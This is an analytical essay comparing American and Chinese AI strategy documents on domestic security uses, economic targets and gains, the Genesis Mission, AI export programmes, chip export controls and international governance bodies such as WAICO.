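The State Council covers social credit in half a sentence. It wants to combine AI with blockchain, a kind of shared and tamper-resistant record, to build a new credit system that makes it cheaper and safer for people to deal with one another. It does not propose an AI that gives every citizen a score, though some foreign readers may expect one.

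### What has changed since 2017

China's State Council made governance one of six fields for AI in its "AI+" opinions of August 2025. It asks for more use of AI in public security management and early warning, and for a better ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". It also wants faster progress on AI for "cyberspace governance", including identifying information precisely and handling risks in real time. In China, that would include finding and removing posts the authorities don't like, though it could also include tackling fraud and hacking.

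The five-year plan of March 2026, in EUCLERA's translation, repeats much of this. The planners want AI to improve monitoring, early warning, command and real-time response, and they list public security management and cyberspace governance among its uses. They are more careful about large language models, which officials are to introduce into government offices in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". Separate guidelines, translated by CSET, are similarly cautious and let departments explore large models for uses including social governance, according to local conditions.

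| Use at home | 2017 plan | 2025 opinions | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | biometrics, video analysis, police products | early warning and management | public security management |
| Online control | not among the listed uses | AI for cyberspace governance | AI for cyberspace governance |
| Courts | evidence, case analysis, reading documents | no mention | no AI in the chapter on law |
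| Social credit | AI and blockchain for a new system | no mention | better data sharing, with no role given to AI |
| Reading the public mood | "group cognition and psychological changes" | no mention | no mention |

The phrase about group psychology has therefore gone, but the aim may remain. The 2025 opinions call for early warning and "proactive situation assessment" online, which could easily include the public mood. The 2026 plan also calls for a "social psychological service system" with crisis intervention. It doesn't connect this system with AI, and the system could be mainly for mental health, for spotting troublemakers or for both.

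The disappearance of the courts matters less than it seems, because the 2026 plan calls for digital platforms for "political and legal work", the Party's term for a field that includes courts, prosecutors and police. The plan also calls for better grid management, in which local authorities divide a neighbourhood into small cells and make someone responsible for each. It mentions technical support for this system without naming AI, but grid workers' reports are the kind of data a model could sort.

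### Abroad for America, at home for China?

The published American texts direct intelligence work mainly at foreigners, while the Chinese ones present control of China's own population as a benefit of AI. Part of this contrast comes from the kinds of documents each government publishes. A Chinese plan for the whole of society is bound to mention the police, but an American national security memorandum usually doesn't have to. Most American policing is also run by states and cities, which write their own rules.

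The recipients of China's 2017 plan included the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and catches spies at home. None of the plan's published tasks concerns collecting intelligence on other countries, but this omission, like others in public texts, proves little. In NSPM-11, Trump asserts that America's competitors already use AI for intelligence, with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. This is a rival's accusation, and he offers no evidence for it in the public text.

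The American texts cover more domestic activity than their emphasis on foreigners suggests. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the FBI, among others. He defined the "national security enterprise" to include any agency that serves "a national security role", which could cover much domestic work. If security agencies helped vet AI companies' staff, they would be looking into people who work for private American employers. EPIC, the privacy group, thinks that Trump pays only "lip service" to civil liberties, although he does forbid unlawful surveillance.

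Biden's memorandum was more open about data on Americans. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their rules on models trained on personal information about identifiable Americans, and on those trained on information that anyone can buy. Companies sell records of people's movements and habits, which a model could combine into a detailed picture of one person's life. Biden also asked the Justice Department for guidance on the constitutional questions, which he wouldn't have needed if the agencies' use of AI had concerned only foreigners.

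Other domestic uses don't appear in strategies. American border officers already use face recognition to check travellers at airports, but neither the Action Plan nor NSPM-11 mentions this. The Action Plan does refer to the AI Use Case Inventory, a list of federal agencies' AI projects that the president's budget office oversees. A reader interested in border control or federal policing would learn more from the inventory than from a national strategy, though intelligence agencies don't have to list their projects in it.

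Despite these qualifications, one difference remains between the Chinese and American texts. The 2026 Chinese plan puts "political security" first among the aims of national security, and defines it as the security of state power, the political system and ideology. In practice this means protecting the Communist Party's rule. The plan also calls for AI in security governance, so the people that AI is supposed to guard against can include peaceful critics of the Party. American agencies have spied on peaceful critics too, as the FBI did on Martin Luther King, but no American text here gives keeping the governing party in power as a purpose of AI.

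## What economic gains do they expect, and for whom?

Both governments expect AI to make their countries much richer. China has set targets in yuan and percentages, while Trump's advisers promise several revolutions at once but give no figures. Both say everyone will benefit, but they have ordered very few measures to make this happen.

### A trillion yuan by 2030

*A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's State Council, set monetary targets for the country's AI industry. The core industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Related industries were to exceed 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same dates. The plan didn't define either group alongside the targets, but "related" presumably covers businesses that build AI into other products, such as carmakers.

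If China met each target exactly, the core industry would grow by about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20 per cent a year after that, fast enough to double in less than four years. Related industries would grow by 38 per cent a year to 2025 and then by 15 per cent. The planners evidently expected AI to spread from technology companies into the rest of the economy mainly in the early 2020s. They called AI a "new engine" for a slowing economy with an ageing population.

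China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, said the country's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. This latest official figure is three times the target for 2025 and already exceeds the target for 2030.

The older figures make this success hard to judge. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) attributes the 51 billion figure to a vice minister. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the "AI industry" at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1 per cent on the year, as Xinhua also reported. That growth rate implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure, so the two must have been measuring different things. On the vice minister's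 measure, China probably missed its first target, because the core industry would have had to triple in 2020 to reach 150 billion, but on CAICT's measure it had passed that target a year early.

| Year | Target for core industry (yuan) | Target for related industries (yuan) | Official figure for the AI industry (yuan) | Label and origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | none | none | 51 billion | "core", ministry |
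| 2020 | 150 billion | 1 trillion | 303.1 billion | "AI industry", CAICT |
| 2024 | none | none | over 900 billion | "AI industry", CAICT |
| 2025 | 400 billion | 5 trillion | over 1.2 trillion | "core", ministry |
| 2030 | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | not yet due | |

The 1.2 trillion yuan probably belongs with CAICT's larger numbers, even though Li called it "core". CAICT had forecast the same amount in December 2025, also calling it "core", according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Later that month, a ministry conference gave a more cautious figure of more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). If the figures for 2020 and 2025 measure the same thing, the industry grew by about 32 per cent a year, well above the 22 per cent in the plan, but they may not measure what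 the State Council meant by the core industry.

CAICT's revenue breakdown for 2024, reported by TechNode (2025), a news site on Chinese technology, covers much more than AI models. Infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, brought in 309.9 billion yuan, and applications brought in 566.5 billion. Models and the software frameworks around them brought in only 31.5 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. AI phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth in applications. Many people who bought an AI phone would have bought a phone anyway, so some of this revenue is ordinary phone spending now counted as AI.

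Infrastructure accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in 2024. Revenue from chips is a cost to the companies that buy them, and those companies gain only if customers later pay enough for their services. Adding up revenue can also count the same chip twice, once when a data centre buys it and again in the fees the data centre charges. Even if all 1.2 trillion yuan were new value, it would be less than 1 per cent of a Chinese economy worth more than 140 trillion. The State Council expected most of the benefit to come from related industries, and Li's announcement, as Xinhua reported it, included no figure to compare with the 5 trillion target.

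### Seventy per cent of what?

Since 2017, Chinese planners have shifted from measuring the AI industry to measuring how much the rest of the country uses AI. In its "AI+" opinions, the State Council (2025) wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" stage by 2035.

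The opinions don't specify whether these are percentages of people, companies, new devices sold or something else. The State Council counts phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables among the devices, so phone makers could bring China much closer to 70 per cent just by replacing old models. The same target also covers agents, and it is far harder to get an agent to handle a factory's orders reliably.

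The opinions are more specific about where AI should be used. Manufacturers are to use it at every stage from design to after-sales service. Farmers are to get help with breeding, drones and robots, and service industries such as finance, law, logistics and trade are also to adopt AI. For consumers, the State Council wants assistants, companionship apps and household robots. Officials have since added a separate plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (available in English from CSET). They intend to select 1,000 model companies for others to learn from and to get three to five general-purpose AI models into deep use in manufacturing.

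Li said more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The figure leaves out the smallest firms, which usually adopt new technology last. He also didn't say how much use counted as adoption, so a company with one chatbot may count the same as one that runs its production line with AI.

The five-year plan of March 2026, in EUCLERA's translation, repeats the six fields of the AI+ initiative but not the 70 and 90 per cent targets. Its closest numerical target is for the core industries of the digital economy to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030, which would require them to grow about 3 per cent a year faster than the whole economy. These industries include much more than AI. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025),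 they were worth 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, and about a third of that came from manufacturing digital products. The planners labelled the target "anticipatory", whereas their targets for forest cover and grain capacity are "binding", so officials have more reason to concentrate on those.

### Three revolutions and a slow hospital

Trump's Action Plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, but gives no growth rate or date for them. Nobody will be able to show that the US missed a target, but US officials also won't be tempted, as China's are, to relabel phones as AI devices to meet one.

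Their accounts of the present are more useful. The White House plan says the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organisations, and singles out healthcare. A hospital that could buy a model to write up patients' notes might still not use it. Its doctors may not trust the model, its lawyers may not know which regulations apply, and there may be no agreed standard for the notes' accuracy. A better model would solve only some of these problems.

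The advisers recommend test sites where companies can try AI tools quickly, with help from regulators, if they agree to share their data and results. They also want the government's standards institute to bring people in healthcare, energy, farming and other fields together to agree on standards and measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". That would measure economic gain better than counting devices. For small companies, they recommend promoting free, downloadable models and creating a financial market in computing power. A start-up could then fix a price today for a month of computing next spring instead of signing a contract for years.

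These recommendations conflict slightly with the plan's attack on red tape. The advisers blame slow adoption partly on complex regulation, but also on a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and a hospital waiting for those standards needs someone to write them.

The advisers promise that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. But they also recommend "rapid retraining" for people who lose their jobs to AI, so they evidently expect some replacement. The Labor Department would pay for the retraining with existing discretionary money, where appropriate, and would explain to states how to use their own emergency funds for laid-off workers. The Treasury would clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. A new research hub at the Labor Department would study AI's effects on jobs and plan for different scenarios.

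These are sensible small measures. Their main weakness is that they all depend on there being another job to retrain for. The advisers do ask the research hub to consider a range of possible effects, but they don't recommend any measures, such as longer unemployment benefits or wage support, to deal with the worst of them.

### The Genesis Mission

Of the gains the United States promises from AI, scientific progress is the one backed by a presidential order. In Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump told the Secretary of Energy to build a shared AI platform for research. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission includes defence work, but most of its priority fields are civilian, such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and manufacturing.

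The platform is supposed to combine government supercomputers, decades of federal scientific data, AI models trained on those data, and robotic laboratories. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model could propose thousands of candidates and an agent could run simulations to discard most of them. A robotic laboratory could make and test the rest, and the results would improve the model's next proposals. The laboratory matters because a computer can suggest materials much faster than people can test them. Trump's Action Plan had warned that AI predictions are "of little use" unless scientists can run more experiments.

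Trump gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order has no overall target. A year later, Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, gave the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7 per cent growth a year. But scientific productivity has no agreed unit. The secretary's annual reports must cover publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances". Publications are the easiest of these to count, but AI could help researchers publish twice as many papers without a matching increase in discoveries.

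The order couldn't supply new money, as LawAI, a legal research group, points out, but funding has followed. By July, the Genesis Mission was a $5 billion effort with several agencies contributing, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. Twelve of the newest are larger "phase II" projects, which share $159 million, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). That is about $13 million each, which is substantial for a research grant but far below the scale of the Manhattan Project.

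Some of the mission's money may have been taken from other scientists' research. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports are right, whatever those scientists would have found should be subtracted from the mission's gains.

### Who would gain?

Companies are the clearest beneficiaries in both the United States and China. The Action Plan offers American firms lighter regulation and federal land for data centres, and the Genesis Mission offers them partnerships with government laboratories. China's five-year plan promises bigger tax deductions for research, cheaper computing for small firms and more government purchases of Chinese inventions. The AI+ opinions also encourage companies to give talented staff shares and stock options, which would make some AI engineers rich.

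China's planners promise other workers more than Trump's advisers do. They want to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent and raise pay in line with productivity, so if AI helped workers produce 10 per cent more, their pay would rise by about 10 per cent. They also want to pay training subsidies directly to firms and trainees, and to survey AI's effects on employment. The State Council would steer AI agents towards dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill.

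The unemployment target in China's plan is only "anticipatory", and the plan relies on minimum wages and collective bargaining to keep pay rising. China has no independent trade unions, so workers have little power to secure a share of the gains if their employer refuses to raise pay.

Neither government says how much revenue it expects from AI. Trump's order promises to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research, which seems to mean more science and growth for each dollar. China's government could profit more directly because it invests in AI companies through state funds. The five-year plan also says the state will keep moving some of its capital into social security funds. Together, these policies could use AI profits to fund pensions, but the plan doesn't connect them.

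The public's share of the economic gains is mostly a hope. The State Council wants "all people to share in the benefits" and lists health assistants, tutoring and better services in the countryside. Trump's advisers say AI will raise living standards for all Americans. Living standards could rise without any special policy, because competition lowers prices and people can benefit from a cheap medicine without owning shares in the company that makes it. But lower prices do little to help people who have just lost their salaries.

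A few passages come closer to describing how gains would be shared. In the AI+ opinions, the State Council encourages experiments in paying data suppliers according to what their data contribute. A hospital whose records helped train a diagnostic model might receive part of the revenue, although its patients might not. The five-year plan also says the government will "explore" how to distribute revenue from data.

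Trump's Genesis order says partnerships must "maximize public benefit" and tells the secretary to write policies on who owns and licenses the resulting inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs. If a company discovered a drug using federal data, the order would allow the government to demand a royalty or a low price, or to let the company keep everything in the hope that it would bring the drug to market sooner.

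China's five-year plan has the strongest tools for sharing economic gains, in a chapter that doesn't mention AI. It would use taxes, social security and transfers between regions to narrow income gaps, and explore better ways to tax capital gains. These measures would redistribute some AI profits along with other profits. The US Action Plan's economic and worker provisions contain nothing similar. Its retraining would help people find new work but would not give them a share of AI profits. The United States already taxes profits and capital gains, so the contrast is more between the two governments' plans than between their tax systems.

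China also has a practical reason to share the gains from AI widely. Its planners admit that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute", meaning that Chinese factories can make more than customers want or can afford. AI would let them make even more. Household robots and companionship apps give people new things to buy, but people still need enough income to buy them. If most of the gains went to a few companies and their engineers, AI could make the problem worse.

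### Inventing AI or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments put too much weight on being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads them most widely through its economy becomes richer than its rivals, whether or not it invented them. In the more familiar account, a country pulls ahead by inventing something, dominating the new industry and collecting the profits.

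His evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt the machines to particular factories. A century later, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips. It never did, which Ding attributes to the wider spread of computers through the American economy. For AI, his theory implies that training many competent engineers matters more than producing a few brilliant ones.

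One objection is that none of these technologies could improve itself. A machine tool helps build other machines, but it can't design a better machine tool. If AI speeds up AI research in the way Bostrom described, rivals might not have decades to catch up. AI could also supply some of the skill that Ding considers scarce. For example, a factory with few engineers might ask an AI agent to install the system.

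This is a serious objection, and three historical cases can't rule it out. But many obstacles to adoption don't come from a lack of intelligence. An agent could install the hospital's software in an afternoon, and the doctors might still distrust it. Even in the Genesis Mission, laboratories need time to test new ideas. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for the economic gains in these documents than for a sudden contest between research labs, where a few months might matter much more.

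As written, China's current strategy fits Ding's theory better than the US strategy does. In 2017, the State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and measured progress by the size of the AI industry, which is close to the account Ding rejects. By 2025, it was setting targets for AI use and naming the industries that should adopt it. Trump's advisers agree with Ding that slow adoption is the bottleneck, but their stated goal is dominance, and their remedies are only recommendations.

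However, spreading a technology well is harder than ordering people to use it. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argued that China is much weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at producing it. A target of 90 per cent could make this worse if local officials push companies to buy agents they don't need. The American proposal to measure productivity at realistic tasks would be a better test of whether adoption is working, if it is carried out.

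## How would each use a lead in its dealings with other countries?

Trump's advisers want American AI to spread abroad as well as at home. In the third part of the White House Action Plan, they argue that the United States leads the world in data centres, chips and models and must turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance". They would build it by selling AI to friendly countries, keeping it from adversaries and shaping international rules. The plan states more directly than any other American text what a lead is for in foreign policy. Biden had also wanted to share AI's benefits, and China's leaders make sharing central to what they tell other countries.

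Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025, which covers all of foreign policy, gives AI high priority but discusses it in little detail and leaves the methods to other documents. The strategy lists five core interests abroad. Four concern regions of the world, and the fifth is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The strategy also counts AI among the technologies that will decide future military power.

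### Selling the whole stack

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on the day the Action Plan came out. In it, he calls for the world to adopt American AI, standards and "governance models", both to strengthen alliances and to "secure our continued technological dominance". He also wants other countries to depend less on AI from America's adversaries.

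The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create an export programme that would invite consortia of companies to propose packages covering the whole AI stack. Each package must include chips and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for a particular use such as farming or medicine.

A bundle suits buyers with few engineers. Without one, a health ministry that wanted AI in its clinics might have to buy chips from one company, a model from another and software from a third, and then get them to work together. Federal agencies can also offer a chosen consortium loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. A lender loses little if the buyer defaults on a guaranteed loan, so it can charge less interest. But Trump created no new fund, and all this help depends on money that Congress appropriates.

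The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026) sets out the detailed terms. An American company must lead each consortium. The department will normally be satisfied if 51 per cent of the hardware's value is American and Americans own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. The terms exclude members, subcontractors and local partners from "countries of concern", a category that includes China. They also exclude Chinese open models, even if an American company supports them. A consortium that uses hardware from a Chinese supplier can still apply, but it must disclose the hardware.

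In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model or the largest share of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. Under this exception, a French company could supply the model for France but not for Morocco.

Each consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but buyers don't have to take them all, so a country could buy American chips through the programme and run its own software on them.

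Selection gives a consortium less than the order might suggest. American officials put its package on a menu for foreign buyers and give it priority in export licensing and in referrals to federal lenders, but they don't guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract. Companies sent in 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had chosen 33 by mid-November, about two months later than its timetable implied. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) describes the list. The 33 are standing teams with no particular customer. Applications for specific deals abroad were to open on 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社.

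The "SI" in the programme's current name stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The packages are still chips, models and business software, and the new name doesn't mean that they are superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued in June that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The selection terms give some reason to worry that it will approve such deals. The department promised to choose every proposal it found to be in the national interest, without ranking them. A proposal has a stronger case if the buyer is undecided between American and Chinese technology and American help could change the decision, but the department doesn't require this.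 A subsidised loan could therefore go to a government that was going to buy Nvidia chips anyway, which would gain the United States very little.

### Withholding chips

The Action Plan also recommends denying adversaries computing power, which it considers essential to both the economy and new military capabilities. To enforce this, it recommends that the government explore chips that can confirm their location. In one proposed method, a chip exchanges timed signals with servers in known places, and a quick enough reply proves that it is nearby. The plan also calls for more checks on buyers in countries where smuggling is likely, especially where the Commerce Department has no export-control officer.

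American and allied controls already cover the main machines for making chips. The advisers would extend them to the subsystems inside those machines, because a Chinese toolmaker that can't buy a finished machine might buy the parts and build its own.

A ban by one country fails if another sells the same goods, so the advisers want allies to copy American controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell what American companies may not. They recommend two kinds of pressure on allies that backfill anyway. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can require a licence for a machine that never passed through the United States. Secondary tariffs would tax a country's exports to America because of its trade with another country. The advisers call the aim "greater international alignment", though an ally that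 complies to avoid a tariff may still disagree with the controls.

The newest controls put pressure on countries that host data centres. A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this route on 19 November 2026 with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

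Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, whereas developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips. The limit covers the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. It also applies after the original sale, if a data centre that started with local customers later takes on Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

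The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian cloud company would have to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Brazil could import the same chips without one. American companies may well be easier to supervise, but the exemption also steers business towards them.

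Governments that "tolerate evasion" risk import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower rank in the American export-control system, even if they are on friendly terms with the United States. Singapore took part in the first meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The following August, the State Department launched a programme, also called Pax Silica, to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Three months later, Singapore was on the list of risky destinations.

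In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote American technology worldwide and to stop others from exploiting it against American security. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is an odd thing for an export agency to say about its own rule, and it suggests that the White House sees chip licences as foreign policy.

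The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same rule to abolish Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of some model weights. Trump's officials had already announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't enforce it, after protests from companies and allies. Since then they have relied more on separate deals and lists of countries. This approach gives buyers less certainty and Washington more room to bargain. It could also include sales to China, since the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

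### Whose standards?

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the format in which a camera system stores a face. Countries with few specialists often copy international standards into their purchasing rules. A company whose product already meets the standard can then sell it unchanged, while competitors have to redesign theirs. Standards for facial recognition can also affect what a system records about people, so choosing one is partly a political decision.

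The White House plan says that the United Nations, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies have too often promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It makes one recommendation, that the State and Commerce departments use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". The plan sets no deadline and names no standard that the United States should try to win.

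The recommendation is also in tension with the administration's dislike of international governance. Michael Kratsios, who signed the plan, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. A country can oppose a treaty and still send good engineers to a standards committee, but its diplomats will find it harder to win votes in organisations whose work it wants to limit.

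Trade may be a more effective way to spread American standards. When the Commerce Department judges an export package, it considers whether the security measures fit American or comparable standards. If a foreign hospital network buys the package, its staff learn American practices by using it, without a committee having to vote on them. The advisers hope for something similar from open models, which anyone can download and modify. They think such models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and that this gives the models "geostrategic value".

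Similarly, in its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council encouraged Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards and to use those standards to promote their products abroad.

### What happened to sharing?

In NSM-25, Biden set the objective of building an international AI governance framework that would promote "worldwide benefits from AI". He gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting norms on safe AI and human rights, including in the UN and with competitors. He also ordered the Pentagon to study developing military AI jointly with allies. Neither order provided chips, models or money for poorer countries.

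The United States and China also cooperated to some extent at the UN in 2024. In March, with China as a co-sponsor, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that also called for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. In July, it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their AI skills. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show that the two governments could agree on language about sharing AI while competing over chips.

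The closest thing to sharing in Trump's own texts is government-supported trade. The International Trade Administration lets consortia include training for local workers in their proposals but doesn't require it. Trade can still spread the benefits of AI, since a country that buys a working system for its clinics may gain more from it than from a declaration about equal access. But countries that borrow to buy such systems must repay the loans, and countries too poor to borrow get nothing from an export programme.

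### China's offer to the Global South

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It calls for giving developing countries more of a say and making AI technology available on open-source terms, and it supports talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. The text doesn't name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target.

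China followed with a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States released its own AI action plan. The Chinese plan's 13 points include computing infrastructure, open-source communities, cooperation on standards, and training for people in developing countries. In his opening speech at the Shanghai conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

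Open models are the most concrete part of China's offer. A university in Nairobi can download one, run it on its own computers and adapt it to Swahili without paying a Chinese company, and nobody in Beijing can later switch it off. But the university still needs chips, which may well be American, and people who know how to use them. The diplomatic texts also don't oblige Chinese companies to keep releasing their best models. If Alibaba or DeepSeek decided that keeping new models private was more profitable, the university would still have the model it had downloaded but couldn't download the newer ones.

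Li's organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), now exists. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That is about 15 per cent of the UN's membership. WAICO is independent of the UN, though its founders promise to uphold the UN Charter. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty and WAICO as intergovernmental.

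In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also warned that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, which applies to China as well as to its rival. The founding agreement's stated aims, that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, are too general to show whether WAICO will distribute computing power and training or mainly hold conferences.

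The idea is older than Xi's initiative. The State Council's 2017 plan already proposed an international AI organisation that would write standards jointly. The same part of the plan encouraged Chinese AI companies to expand abroad and called for faster use of AI in Belt and Road countries. The proposal therefore first appeared as part of an industrial policy, though WAICO may still serve poorer countries well.

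### What a third country gets and gives

The best example of American terms is the agreement with Qatar on 23 November 2026, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies run. Qatar would therefore host a large computing industry, but Americans would operate up to two-thirds of it.

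In return, the agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the American government will monitor compliance. The U.S. Department of Commerce also links the deal to an economic partnership from May 2025, which it values at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes Qatari investment in the United States. That figure is hard to take literally, since Qatar's economy produces a little over $200 billion a year. The department doesn't describe the investment as a condition for the chips, but Qatari officials almost certainly see the connection.

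| Offer | What the country gets | What it gives or accepts |
|---|---|---|
| American export package | chips, cloud services, models, security or applications, perhaps with a federal loan | payment, no Chinese partners in the project, usually an American-owned model |
| Chip agreement like Qatar's | a large, capped supply of advanced chips | security rules, customer checks and American monitoring |
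| Licences for the five listed countries | chips after case-by-case approval, or through American companies | limits on large Chinese cloud customers, and action against evasion |
| Membership of WAICO | a voice in a new organisation | diplomatic support for a body that China proposed and hosts |
| Chinese open model | a model to keep and modify | its own chips and engineers, and the risk of built-in censorship |

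America's AI Action Plan offers the American AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" without defining membership. It also recommends a diplomatic strategy to get key allies to adopt matching export controls, so close allies would have to give up sales to China as part of the deal. For the Netherlands or Japan, which make chipmaking machines, the lost sales could exceed what they spend on American AI.

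### Dependence or partnership?

China and the United States both talk about shared benefits when they address other governments, and about foreign markets when they instruct their own officials. Xi's 2023 initiative, which was addressed to foreign governments, emphasizes shared benefits, much as Biden's diplomats did at the UN. China's 2017 plan and Trump's export order were both written for officials, and the plan is as interested in foreign markets as the order is. Someone who compared only Xi's initiative with Trump's order would probably conclude that China wants partners while the United States wants customers, because the two documents were written for different audiences.

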